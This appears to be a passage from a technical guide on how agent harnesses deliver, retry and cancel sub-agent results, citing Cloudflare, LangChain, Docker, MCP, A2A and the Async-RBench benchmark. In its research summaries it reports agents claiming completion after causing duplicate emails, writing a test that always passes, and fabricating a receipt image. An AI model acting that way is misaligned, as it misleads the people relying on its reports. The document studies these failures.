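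**Polling** with a model is expensive. Suppose the parent checks on the nine-minute review every 30 seconds and its conversation has 50,000 tokens. It makes 18 checks, and each one sends the conversation to the model again:

18 × 50,000 = 900,000 tokens

The only information in seventeen of the answers is that the review is still running. Longer intervals between checks use less compute but delay the news that the review has finished, on average by half the interval. A program can poll with far less compute because it needs no model. *Background execution*, in the documentation for the AI application framework Genkit, shows a program that checks once a second to update a progress display.

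**A wait call** replaces those 18 checks with one or two. Docker's version takes between 1 and 100 task IDs and returns when all of the tasks have ended or the time runs out. The limit is 300 seconds by default and an hour at most. If a parent starts the tests (12 minutes), the changelog (4) and the security review (9) and then waits for all three with the default limit, this happens:

- At minute 5, the call times out and returns the finished changelog, along with whatever the other two have produced so far.
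- The parent calls again. At minute 10, it gets the security review, which has been ready for a minute.
- A third call returns at minute 12 with the test results.

With a one-hour limit, a single call would return all three results together at minute 12, when the last sub-agent finishes. This is called batched delivery. A parent that needs the changelog early can wait for only that task.

In both Genkit and Docker, a timeout ends the wait but leaves the sub-agents running. A parent that mistakes a timeout for a failure may start a second sub-agent on a job that is nearly done. Docker also shortens each result in the wait call to 4 KiB, very roughly 1,000 tokens of English, and marks it as truncated. The parent should use the task ID to fetch the full text before relying on the result.

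**A completion notification** means the parent doesn't have to check whether a sub-agent has finished. In LangChain's Deep Agents, where notifications were still in beta in late 2026, the notification wakes an idle parent if the parent and its sub-agents run in a single deployment. LangChain doesn't guarantee this for sub-agents on separate servers, where the parent may not receive the notification until its next run starts. The harness adds the notification to the parent's conversation as a user message, with the task ID and status attached so that an application can display it differently from something a person typed. In Claude Code, the notification arrives in a later turn and includes the report itself.

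A long turn can delay this news. In the release example, suppose the changelog shows at minute 4 that the upgrade guide is wrong, and the parent is writing that guide in one turn until minute 6. If the harness holds the notification until the turn ends, the parent starts over at minute 6 and finishes at minute 12, two minutes later than if it had read the changelog immediately. The tests also end at minute 12, so the delay doesn't make the whole job finish later, but it would if the tests were shorter.

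Cloudflare can also notify the parent before the sub-agent ends. A developer names milestones, such as "sources-gathered", and chooses how the harness responds to each one. In "narrate" mode, the harness adds a status line to the chat without running the model. In "react" mode, it starts a model turn so the parent can begin work that depends on the milestone. This uses a model request, which probably isn't worthwhile for most milestones.

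A **webhook** is a web address that an application gives a server to call when something happens. LangChain's server can call one whenever a sub-agent's run finishes. The call includes the thread ID, run ID, status and metadata. The application can then use the thread ID to look up the result and email it to someone or show it on a page. Unless the developer turns off parent notifications, the parent also receives a notification. A webhook is useful when, for example, a customer ordered a report an hour ago and nobody has the chat open any more.

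### Polling loops and old statuses

LangChain's system prompt tells the parent to give the user the task ID after launching a sub-agent and not to check on the task, so that it doesn't poll in a loop. LangChain advises developers to repeat the rule in their own instructions if the model polls anyway. The rule works best with notifications, because without them a parent that stops checking won't learn that the sub-agent has finished until the user writes again.

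A parent can also make the opposite mistake and not check when it should. Suppose it checks on the review at minute 2 and gets the status "running", which stays in its context window. When the user asks at minute 20 how the review is going, the model may repeat that status even though the review ended at minute 9. To prevent this, LangChain's prompt includes the rule that "task statuses in conversation history are always stale". If that fails, developers can require a fresh check or list call before the parent reports any status.

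Both remedies are instructions, which a model can ignore. A harness could avoid the second fault more reliably by attaching the current statuses to every user message, which would add a few tokens each time.

### Where to keep the task ID

A parent that loses a task ID can't fetch the report or stop the sub-agent, which keeps running and costing money. LangChain keeps the ID in a record outside the message history, where summaries can't drop it. The record also holds the sub-agent's name and run ID.

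A restart can also erase a record kept outside the message history if that record is only in memory. Genkit tells developers to store the ID before the user leaves the page, so that another browser session can pick up the task. Claude Code includes the IDs in the transcripts' file names, so they survive on disk. Since version 2.1.299, the names that Claude gives to sub-agents also survive a restart, but only if Claude gave them after the last summary of the conversation. For an older name, the user has to find the ID in the files and give it to Claude.

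### Delivery that survives a restart

Keeping the ID doesn't help if the result itself gets lost. A sub-agent that imports data for an hour can easily outlast the program that started it. Cloudflare's platform can remove an agent from memory and load it again later, and installing new code interrupts it as well. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point*, a release note from June 2026, introduced detached runs designed for these conditions. Delivery works like this:

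1. The parent's program starts the sub-agent and registers the run, together with the name of a method to call at the end, such as `onImportDone`. It must be a name, because a function that exists only in memory disappears with the memory.
2. If the parent's program is still in memory when the sub-agent ends, it calls the method right away. Cloudflare calls this the fast path.
3. A scheduled check looks for runs that the fast path missed. It asks each sub-agent for its status and delivers any result it finds. A sub-agent with no record of the run may only just have started, so the check keeps watching and doesn't count it as failed.

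Cloudflare normally promises to deliver each result exactly once, so the method runs once per result. After a crash, it promises only at-least-once delivery.

The system has to run the method and record that it ran. If it crashes after running the method but before recording it, the restarted system finds no record and runs the method again. If it instead records the delivery first and then crashes, the method never runs and the result is lost. A designer can combine the two steps in a single database transaction when the method only writes to that database, but not when it sends an email or charges a card. For most work, a duplicate does less harm than a lost result.

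Cloudflare therefore requires methods to be idempotent, which means that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Marking an import as "ready" is idempotent, but adding its 40,000 rows to a running total isn't, because a second run would count the rows twice.

To ignore repeated calls safely, the method should compare both the run ID and the status. When a run exceeds its time limit, 24 hours by default, the parent gets the status "interrupted". If the sub-agent finishes anyway, Cloudflare calls the method again, with the status "completed" and the real result. A method that compares only run IDs would ignore that second call and lose the result. Cloudflare compares both values itself when a developer sets `notify: true`, which has the harness post the result in the chat for the parent's model. If the developer sets both `notify` and their own method, Cloudflare only calls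 the method and doesn't post the result.

If the parent's program can't tell whether it already started a sub-agent, it can safely repeat the launch with the same run ID, because Cloudflare won't start a duplicate.

Other systems give weaker guarantees, which are good enough for a five-minute job with someone at the keyboard. Nous Research's Hermes keeps results in memory for one hour. After a restart, reconnecting fails, and Hermes doesn't start a replacement. In Docker, shutting down the program stops its background sub-agents. Docker may also discard old results when its task history is full, so a parent should collect results before it starts many more sub-agents.

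### Results from separately built systems

In all of these designs, one harness or one supplier's software manages both the parent and the sub-agent. When a travel company's agent gives a job to a mapping company's agent, the two systems need an agreed way to return a result that takes an hour to produce. Two open protocols provide a way to do this. The Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to outside tools, and a tool can itself run an agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

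The Model Context Protocol's tool calls normally block. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* gives a practical reason to avoid this for long jobs, which is that many programs along a network connection cut it off if nothing happens for more than a few seconds. The protocol's current rules date from 28 July 2026, and the *Tasks* specification of the Model Context Protocol sets out the exchange:

1. The client, the program that calls the tool, declares in its request that it can handle tasks.
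2. The server decides whether to return the result immediately or to return a task ID. With the ID come a suggested polling interval and a time after which the server may delete the task. The server must have stored the task before it replies, so even an immediate first check will find it.
3. The client polls with the ID until the task ends.
4. The last answer contains the result, in the form the original call would have returned.

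The specification's example has an interval of five seconds between checks and a lifetime of one hour. At that rate, a nine-minute review takes 108 checks, six times as many as in the earlier example, but a program makes them, so they needn't use any tokens. A client can also subscribe to notifications if the server offers them, and each notification contains everything a check would have returned, including the final result. With a one-hour lifetime, a client that reconnects more than an hour after starting a task may find that the result is gone.

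The protocol's earlier version, from November 2025, required a separate blocking request to collect the result. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, says the new version also removed the request that listed a client's tasks. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a server had no natural way to limit the list to that client's tasks. A client that loses a task ID can no longer look it up, and the specification advises clients to keep their IDs in durable storage.

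In A2A, the unit of work is also a task with an ID, and the task produces an artifact. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* divides an artifact into parts, which can hold text, file references or structured data, so one result can combine the three forms of report. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol doesn't cover what the other company's agent does internally. A parent that needs to check the result usually has no transcript to open, so it should request the supporting evidence as part of the artifact.

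An A2A client can poll, keep a connection open for live updates, or supply a webhook. The A2A project's 2025 documentation recommended the webhook for tasks that last minutes, hours or days, and for clients such as phones that can't stay connected. After the server calls the webhook, the client normally fetches the full task, according to the project's newer guide, *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*.

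A client that loses its live connection can reconnect only while the task is still active. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's calls, specifies an error if the task has already ended. If the connection breaks at minute 8 and the task ends at minute 9, a client that tries to reconnect at minute 10 gets this error. The error doesn't indicate whether the task succeeded, so the client has to fetch the result with an ordinary check.

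A2A took the opposite approach to lost task IDs from the Model Context Protocol. Its version 1.0 added a request that lists tasks, up to 100 per page, with an option to show only those still running. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that has lost its IDs can use this list to find its work again, and the list contains only tasks the client has permission to see.

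## Errors, partial results and cancelled tasks

When a sub-agent's run ends without a complete result, the harness may deliver an error, part of a report or nothing.

| How the run ends | What the parent usually receives | What the parent can do next |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model or network error | An error message, often with the last text the sub-agent wrote | Resume the sub-agent once the error clears, or start again |
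| Limit on turns or time | The output so far, marked as partial, or only a timeout error | Resume, or set a smaller task |
| Refusal | A report that declines the task, or an error from a safety check | Tell the user, or continue without that part |
| Cancellation | First an acknowledgement, later a final status | Wait for the final status, then check what the sub-agent changed |
| Crash of the harness | Nothing until the restart, then a lost or interrupted run | Reconnect if the system allows it, or start again |
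| The parent ends first | Nothing | Another agent, a program or a person has to collect the result or stop the run |

When a sub-agent stops early, the harness usually reports the reason but not which files and accounts the sub-agent had already changed. The parent should identify those changes before it tries again.

### API errors in Claude Code

Claude Code retries a failed model request up to ten times, waiting longer each time, before it reports an error. It doesn't resend the request if the connection fails after the model has completed a tool call but before it has finished its response, because doing so could run the same tool call twice. Instead, Claude Code keeps the completed part, runs the call and continues from its result. If a sub-agent's interrupted response contains only text, Claude Code prompts the sub-agent to continue.

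Suppose these measures fail, and a rate limit ends the nine-minute security review at minute 7. What the parent receives depends on the mode:

- **Foreground, with some text written.** The tool call returns the partial text, with a note that the sub-agent didn't finish its task.
- **Foreground, with no text written.** The tool call fails with "Agent terminated early due to an API error" and the details. This happens even if the sub-agent has made dozens of tool calls.
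- **Background.** The harness marks the sub-agent as failed. The notification names the error and includes the sub-agent's last output.

If an API error stops a foreground reviewer that has read files for seven minutes but written nothing, the reviewer returns no findings. Its transcript still contains everything it read, so resuming it wastes less work than starting again. Before version 2.1.199, the parent received the text of the API error as if it were the sub-agent's result.

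When a sub-agent exhausts a session limit, the parent usually has to stop too until the limit resets, because both draw on the same usage allowance. For some other failures, a user can configure fallback models. The sub-agent then finishes on a different model, and its report opens with a line naming the new one. That line matters if a weaker model finished a security review.

### Partial output and resuming

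A sub-agent's definition can set `maxTurns`, which limits how many rounds of the agent loop the sub-agent may run. When the sub-agent reaches the limit, Claude Code returns the output so far and, since version 2.1.246, marks it as partial. Without that mark, the parent agent could treat a review of 40 out of 85 files as complete.

The parent can then resume the sub-agent by sending a message to its ID. The sub-agent keeps its history, so it doesn't have to read the 40 files again. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.304 a sub-agent could lose its most recent work if the parent resumed it right after it finished.

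Resuming works well for a sub-agent that was making progress when it reached the limit. If it reached the limit by repeating a failed command, resuming keeps those attempts in its history, and a new sub-agent with an improved task message will probably do better.

If a harness retries failed sub-agents, their time limits need to leave time for a retry. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, gives a sub-agent half of its parent's time by default and retries it if it fails. If the parent has 60 minutes, the sub-agent gets 30. If it times out and a second attempt gets another 30, the parent has no time left to use the result. A developer can lower the fraction to a tenth to leave time for a retry.

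### Refusals

A model that declines a task normally replies without a tool call, which is also how a successful run ends. The harness may therefore record a refusal as a normal completion, and the parent has to recognise it from the text.

Other refusals come from checks outside the model. If an organisation's own policy check denies a request, Claude Code doesn't send it again, even to a fallback model, because the objection is to the content. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of a person. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the sub-agent stops, and the parent gets whatever it has produced with a note about the cause. Trying again later is reasonable in that case, because the classifier hasn't judged the action unsafe.

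### A request to cancel and a confirmed stop

The `cancel` call in Hermes is cooperative. It asks the sub-agent to stop at its next safe boundary and returns the status `CANCEL_REQUESTED`. Nous Research specifies that this status never means the run has ended. The parent learns that the run has ended only when a later `wait` or `result` call returns a final status, such as `CANCELLED`.

Suppose a sub-agent is updating 500 customer records in batches of 50, and the parent cancels it during the fifth batch. If the next safe boundary comes at the end of the batch, the sub-agent stops after 250 records. If the parent starts a replacement as soon as it sees `CANCEL_REQUESTED`, two agents will be writing to the same records. The updates to the 250 records remain in place after the stop is confirmed.

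Google's Agent Development Kit passes a stop signal through the whole program, and each component checks it at set points. *Cancel agent runs* explains that events already saved in the session stay there, while unfinished ones are lost. The run then ends without raising an error, so a program that looks only for errors will mistake a cancelled run for a completed one. Google's sample tool handles this well by checking the signal before each item and, if cancelled, returning a "cancelled" status with the number of items it has processed.

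Some systems cancel a task by killing its process. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager agent can kill agents that operate virtual computers, and their partial work doesn't count towards the final answer. The manager's instructions therefore describe cancellation as wasteful, but suggest it when an agent keeps hitting the same error, is stuck at a login page, or is doing work that another agent's finding has made pointless.

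In Claude Code, whether the parent can resume a stopped sub-agent depends on who stopped it. If the parent did, its next message to the sub-agent resumes it once the stopped run has exited. If a person did, the harness rejects the parent's message and reports that the sub-agent was cancelled. This prevents the parent from accidentally restarting something the person wanted stopped.

None of these methods reverses what the sub-agent has done. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from a conversation undoes neither a file write nor a request to an outside service. Snapshots can help with files. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, restores both the conversation and the agent's working environment to an earlier checkpoint, and reuses logged tool results instead of running the tools again. It can't undo outgoing actions such as sending an email, so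 a better protection for those is to hold them in a buffer and check them before they go out.

### Why "all done" doesn't mean "all succeeded"

Docker's wait tool returns a field called `all_done`, which is true when every requested task has succeeded, failed or been stopped.

In the release example, the parent waits for the tests, the changelog and the security review. The changelog is complete, an API error has ended the security review, and someone has stopped the tests. Once the tests have shut down, `all_done` is true. If the parent publishes at that point, the release will be untested, so the parent needs to read each task's status first.

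The `all_done` field can also stay false after all the work has ended. If one of the task IDs is wrong, Docker reports that task as `not_found` and leaves the field false. A parent that keeps calling the tool until the field turns true will then never stop calling it.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* has a similar problem. When the manager cancels a task, the harness puts a placeholder beginning with `[CANCELLED]` in place of its result, and dependent tasks run as if the cancelled task had succeeded. The manager has instructions to remove the cancelled task from the inputs of the final summary. If it doesn't, the agent that writes the summary receives the placeholder as a source.

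### After a crash

When the harness crashes, it can't send the parent an error. After a restart, a parent in Hermes or Docker should treat any sub-agents that were running as interrupted. A sub-agent can also crash on its own. Warp's *agent process failed*, an error reference for cloud agents, covers a process that runs out of memory or exits unexpectedly. Warp marks such a task as failed and not retryable, but automatically retries tasks that hit temporary infrastructure faults.

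Cloudflare tries to reconnect. If the parent restarts while a sub-agent is running, the parent attaches to it again and follows its output. It gives up after two minutes without progress, but any new output resets the clock. The failure message that Cloudflare then returns has two useful fields:

- `childStillRunning` shows whether the sub-agent was still working when the parent stopped waiting. If it was, the parent should repeat the call with the same run ID, which reconnects to the existing run.
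- `retryable` is true for an interrupted run and false for a genuine error or a deliberate cancellation. It means that another attempt could succeed. It doesn't mean that another attempt is harmless, since the first may already have charged a card.

### Abandoned runs

A detached sub-agent can outlive the agent that started it. This rarely happens with nested sub-agents in an interactive Claude Code session, because a sub-agent that starts others in the background waits for them before it finishes. In scripts with fork mode turned off, the parent sub-agent doesn't wait, and a nested sub-agent that outlasts it reports to the main conversation.

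On a server, there may be nobody left to receive the report. Cloudflare doesn't pass the parent's stop signal to a detached run, because the run is meant to continue after the parent's turn. If the parent is stopped, the sub-agent keeps running until it finishes, reaches a time limit, or someone cancels it by its run ID. LangChain stores the parent's thread ID with each sub-agent's thread, so an operator can find a stopped parent's sub-agents.

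When Cloudflare's default 24-hour limit expires, the parent stops watching the sub-agent and shuts it down. Cloudflare explained in its June 2026 release note that abandoned runs would otherwise hold a concurrency slot forever. A stuck sub-agent takes up a slot for running sub-agents just as a working one does.

The average number of slots that stuck runs occupy is the rate at which they occur multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose a service has ten slots and three runs get stuck each day:

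- With a 24-hour limit: 3 per day × 1 day = 3 slots
- With a one-hour limit: 3 per day × 1/24 day = 0.125 slots

The default therefore reduces this service's capacity by almost a third. It also does little to limit spending. A sub-agent caught in a loop that sends 50,000 tokens to its model every 30 seconds would use 144 million tokens in 24 hours. A developer who knows that an import takes 20 minutes should set a limit nearer to one hour, as Cloudflare does in its example.

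A short time limit can end a run that is slow but working, so Cloudflare adds a second limit based on progress. Once a sub-agent has reported progress, the parent stops waiting if it receives nothing more from it for an hour. A sub-agent that never reports has only the 24-hour limit, which is a good reason to have long-running sub-agents report regularly.

Claude Code limits the number of running sub-agents to 20, but it doesn't check this limit when resuming a finished sub-agent. The resumed sub-agent still takes a slot, so a parent that resumes several can exceed the limit.

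### One email out of two

A parent tells a sub-agent to email two customers, Adams and Baker, about a price change. The sub-agent emails Adams, and then an API error ends its run. The parent receives a failure message and still has to get the email to Baker.

**A blind retry** starts a fresh sub-agent with the original task message. It knows nothing about the first attempt, so Adams gets two emails.

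**Resuming** the first sub-agent continues its conversation, which contains the call that emailed Adams and the mail service's confirmation, so the sub-agent can see that only Baker is left to email. This requires no preparation, but it works only if the transcript has survived.

**A retry with a record of completed actions** keeps the record outside the sub-agent's conversation, so it works even if the transcript is gone. The mail tool writes "Adams: started" before it sends the email and "Adams: sent" after the confirmation. The parent gives this record to a fresh sub-agent, which emails Baker. The tool should write the record, because a sub-agent that crashes can't record what it has just done.

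Checkpoints can serve as such a record, but only if they separate one action from the next. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares two agent frameworks. LangGraph resumes from a checkpoint and reruns all later steps, including their tool calls, while CrewAI skips tasks that the checkpoint records as completed. If one step or task sends both emails, neither framework has a checkpoint between them, so Adams may get the same email twice. Each email should therefore be its own step. Cloudflare describes the same limit in its experimental version of the Codex loop, which reuses the results of completed steps after a restart but may rerun an interrupted step.

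A failure during the first email is harder to handle. The request to the mail service times out, so the transcript contains a call without a confirmation, the record still has "Adams: started", and the email may or may not have been sent.

| Method | Adams's email confirmed before the failure | Adams's email unconfirmed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Blind retry | Adams gets two emails | Adams gets one or two emails |
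| Resume | Only Baker gets a new email | The sub-agent has to check or ask |
| Retry with a record | Only Baker gets a new email | The sub-agent has to check or ask |
| Resume or record, with an idempotency key | Only Baker gets a new email | The sub-agent can safely send Adams's email again |

The obvious check is to search the Sent folder. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested this kind of recovery in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The agents worked alone rather than as sub-agents, but they faced the same uncertainty. When an action had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, because the check found nothing and the agent sent a second request before the first arrived.

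Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the job within a time *T* if the first request was lost, and the Sent folder lags by λ. If the first request is delayed by more than *T* + λ rather than lost, every check the agent makes before resending returns the same result as if the request were lost. The agent therefore resends, and Adams gets both emails.

Waiting before the check helps if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a 120-second wait led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the figure was only 84% even with a one-hour wait, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

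An **idempotency key** is a label that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of repeating the action. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents used the keys without further prompting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

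Keeping the key the same is harder when a different sub-agent makes the second attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. This suits one agent repeating one call, but a replacement sub-agent has a new ID and will probably word the email differently. It would therefore produce a new key, and the mail service would accept the second email. The parent should choose a key for each action itself, such as `price-change-adams`, and include the same key in the task message for every attempt.

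Many mail services may not accept keys, and the simulated one in Li's test didn't. Its Sent folder also lagged by two minutes. In such a case, the sub-agent should report Adams's email as uncertain and let a person decide. Li's results support this. Actions the agents couldn't check led to duplicates in 13% of episodes with such faults, compared with about 30% for actions without keys that they could check, because the agents usually asked the simulated operator when they couldn't check. The parent also shouldn't rely on the sub-agent to mention a duplicate, since the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they caused one.

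## Results that arrive after the parent has moved on

A complete, on-time report can still mislead the parent if something has changed since the sub-agent did the work. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) gives the example of a parent that uses sub-agents to repair a code repository. One sub-agent reports that the tests pass, and another then finishes a cleanup that changes the code. The first report was correct when it was written, but it no longer covers the current code, and no message marks it as out of date. Only the parent has both reports, so only the parent can notice that the cleanup undermines the test result.

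The parent now has to adapt its own patch to the new code, keep C's server setup, and rerun the tests the cleanup affects, without repeating finished work. If it ignores the cleanup, it releases untested code. If it starts over, it throws away good work, may repeat actions such as sending a message, and uses up calls that the rest of the task needs.

Database engineers call A's problem a stale read. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents are especially prone to it because a tool call takes milliseconds while a model may reason for minutes, which gives other agents plenty of time to change what the model has read. The paper also describes a stale correction, in which one agent corrects a plan after another has started on the old version.

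### How the benchmark controls the timing

Async-RBench tests how a parent handles such reports. Its 200 tasks cover eight situations, with 25 tasks each. Zeng and colleagues adapted them from five existing benchmarks for terminal work, desktop applications, software engineering and cooperation between agents. An earlier benchmark, *ClawArena-Team* (2026), changes workspace files between rounds but doesn't score the parent's response to each report separately.

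In an ordinary detached run, the order of the reports depends on how fast each sub-agent happens to be, so two parents rarely face the same situation. Async-RBench therefore puts a controller between the sub-agents and the parent:

1. The sub-agents run at the same time in separate workspaces while the parent works.
2. When a sub-agent finishes, the controller holds its report until the task reaches a chosen state. For example, the parent may first have to receive another report or create a certain file.
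3. The controller adds at most one new report to a request to the parent's model. The parent then gets between one and four responses, by default, before the next report can arrive.
4. If the task never reaches the chosen state, the controller releases the report after a maximum time and logs the reason.

The controller doesn't indicate to the parent whether a report is still valid. The artificial timing makes runs comparable but doesn't show how often these situations occur in practice. Real reports can also arrive close together or in the middle of other work. For instance, the harness in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) can attach reports to the results of unrelated tool calls.

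For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also ran every task with batched delivery, where all the reports arrive together at the end. They ran each of nine agents three times per task in each delivery mode, for 600 runs per agent per mode. The parent and its sub-agents always used the same model.

### Scoring one response

Each task has one key event, usually the arrival of a particular report. For that event, the researchers wrote an Event Response Contract, which the agents never see. It lists what the parent must change, keep, avoid and check again, and the outcome that must hold when the run ends. It doesn't prescribe the order of the steps.

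Each part gets a score between 0 and 1. The process score *P* is the average of the first four parts, leaving out any that don't apply, and *Q* is the score for the outcome. The two count equally in the Dynamic Replanning Score:

score = 100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal on image generation when a late report added requirements for speed, memory use and the efficiency of the image encoding.

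| Part of the contract | Requirement | Score |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Change | Add the new requirements to the proposal | 1 |
| Keep | Retain the original premises and quality goals | 1 |
| Avoid | None for this event | Left out |
| Check again | Review the revised proposal | 0 |
| Outcome | The final proposal meets the old and new requirements | 1 |

The process score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 2/3, and the outcome score is 1:

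100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 83.3

The parent lost points because it never reviewed the revised proposal, even though the proposal was fine. A parent that sends the same message twice and then apologises also loses process points, because a later repair doesn't undo a prohibited action.

### What the nine agents scored

The nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 overall. The table gives their average score and a benchmark example for each situation.

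| Situation | Example | Correct response | Mean score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Late but authoritative result | Invoice details arrive after the parent has checked its summary table | Adopt them and verify the record | 29.1 |
| Outdated result | An old offer arrives after the parent has saved a new agreement | Keep the new agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | New evidence on slow database writes arrives after the parent has ranked the causes | Weigh the evidence and revise the ranking | 31.2 |
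| Duplicate report | A message that work is complete arrives again | Repeat nothing | 8.6 |
| Partial, then complete result | Extracted columns arrive before the merged spreadsheet | Treat the columns as provisional | 21.3 |
| Failed sub-agent | A sub-agent declines its part of a delivery order | Reassign that part only | 12.2 |
| Wider scope | An audio file for a whole slideshow arrives after the parent has planned for one slide | Extend playback to all the slides | 57.5 |
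| Delayed worker | An important diagnosis is late while fewer sub-agents can run | Choose between waiting and cancelling | 60.7 |

In several of these situations, arrival order does not reliably show which report is most current. In a task about a security hole in the web framework Bottle, one sub-agent reported that it had rewritten the repository's history. A second report, on a patch, arrived later, but its tests had run on the history from before the rewrite.

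Conflicting reports may also both be right. In another task, scanners looked for a secret saved in a Git repository. One searched the current files and the reachable history and found nothing. Another searched Git's whole object store and found the secret in an object that no branch pointed to any more. A parent that took a majority vote could have left the secret in place. The parent had to compare what each scanner had searched, which is easier when the reports list it.

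Duplicate reports have a low mean, but the gap between 8.6 and 60.7 doesn't prove that they are the hardest to handle. Async-RBench gives a run zero if the parent ends it before the scored report arrives. That is reasonable if the report contained a correction, but a parent that finishes before a duplicate arrives has missed nothing. The published means combine these zeros with genuine mistakes, and the eight situations use different tasks.

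Two further conditions show what the score measures. Zeng and colleagues ran both on three of the agents, starting each condition from the same point, just before the scored report.

| Condition | Scores of the three agents |
| :- | :- |
| The agent continues as it would have without the report | 3.7 to 16.1 |
| The agent responds freely to the report | 19.2 to 39.7 |
| A program written for the event carries out a correct response | 96.4 to 98.8 |

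The last row shows that a parent could have met nearly all the requirements, although the reference program, unlike the agents, knew them in advance. The first row is above zero because an agent that ignores a report may still leave valid work alone. All three agents made some use of the reports, but their scores were much closer to those in the no-information condition than to the reference program's.

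The researchers also labelled the problems in 106 of the asynchronous runs. The most common problem was unreliable checking. One parent wrote a test that printed "FAIL" when something went wrong but didn't signal an error, so the test always passed. Another couldn't find a receipt and generated an image of one with invented contents.

### Success with asynchronous and batched delivery

Task success, the share of runs that meet all of the task's goals, was lower with asynchronous delivery for every agent.

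| Agent | Response score | Success, batched | Success, asynchronous |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
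| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2 | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Mean | 32.6 | 29.7% | 26.0% |

A difference of two or three points over 600 runs could easily be chance for a single agent, but nine differences in the same direction are harder to explain that way. If each agent were equally likely to do better in either mode, the probability of all nine differences being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%.

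The parent also used more tokens with asynchronous delivery in all nine cases. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the parent's token use doubled, while the sub-agents' hardly changed.

None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026. Li's study of repeated actions, published a month earlier, already included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Stronger models would probably score higher on Async-RBench, but the results don't show by how much, or whether the gap between the two delivery modes would close.

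Zeng and colleagues looked at tasks that agents solved only with batched delivery and found two ways the asynchronous runs failed. They don't claim that the delivery mode caused either failure.

In a scheduling task, the parent, Qwen3.5 27B, finished too early. It received a validation report and gave its final answer while another sub-agent still had the second set of plans in its workspace. This ended the run and cancelled the sub-agent before it could deliver the plans. With batched delivery, the parent received both sets and passed. In this benchmark, the parent's first call to finish ends the run, but in an interactive Claude Code session, a parent that ends its turn too early gets another turn when the completion notification arrives.

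**The parent acted before it had looked at the evidence.** In another task, agents had to recover a database from an encrypted log. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 opened the database before any report had arrived, without first backing up or decoding the log, and then filled in records from assumptions. All 11 record IDs were there, but one value was still 100 instead of 150. In the batched runs, the same models found the key and decoded the log first. The sub-agents' reports didn't contain the full answer in either mode, so the batched parents succeeded because they examined the log themselves.

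In tests with three agents, Zeng and colleagues told the parent to rebuild its whole remaining plan after every report while keeping finished work. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers didn't report whether the parents actually rebuilt their plans. Even a parent that did would have had no new information about which work a report affected. In the repository example, it would still have had to work out that B's cleanup made A's test result obsolete.

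### Version stamps

A harness can supply some of that missing information by stamping each report with the version of the code that the sub-agent worked on. If A's report reads "tests pass at commit a81f" and the repository is now at commit c07d, the harness can mark the report as outdated without calling a model. In the Bottle task, the patch report listed the tested commits and the cleanup report listed the new ones, but the parent had to compare them.

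In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested version stamps with a manager agent and up to eight sub-agents that wrote code in one shared workspace. Their system, STORM, gives every file a version number and records which version each agent has read. When an agent tries to write to a file, STORM accepts the change only if none of the files the agent has read have changed since it read them. Otherwise, STORM returns the current content of the file the agent wanted to change and a list of the other files it read that have since changed, and the agent can try again.

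With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most four sub-agents, the team passed an average of 82.5% of each repository's tests on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write the missing code of software libraries. A team with separate Git worktrees passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With two other models, the team also beat the worktree team, but the single agent had the best average. STORM also had agents leave comments about the purpose of their code, so the stamps may not explain the whole gain.

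These results complicate the usual advice to give each sub-agent its own worktree, because an agent working that way can't see another agent's latest changes to a function it relies on. With STORM, the agent learns of the change at its next write, while it can still adjust. But STORM only checks edits to files, so it wouldn't catch an outdated report of passing tests. To protect the parent in the repository example, the harness would have to apply the same check when the parent relies on a report. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

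### Recorded dependencies

A stamp for the whole repository is easy to add, but it marks too many results as outdated. If B corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, the commit changes and A's test result is marked outdated, even though it is still valid. A stamp for only the module that A tested can miss outdated results, because the module may depend on code elsewhere.

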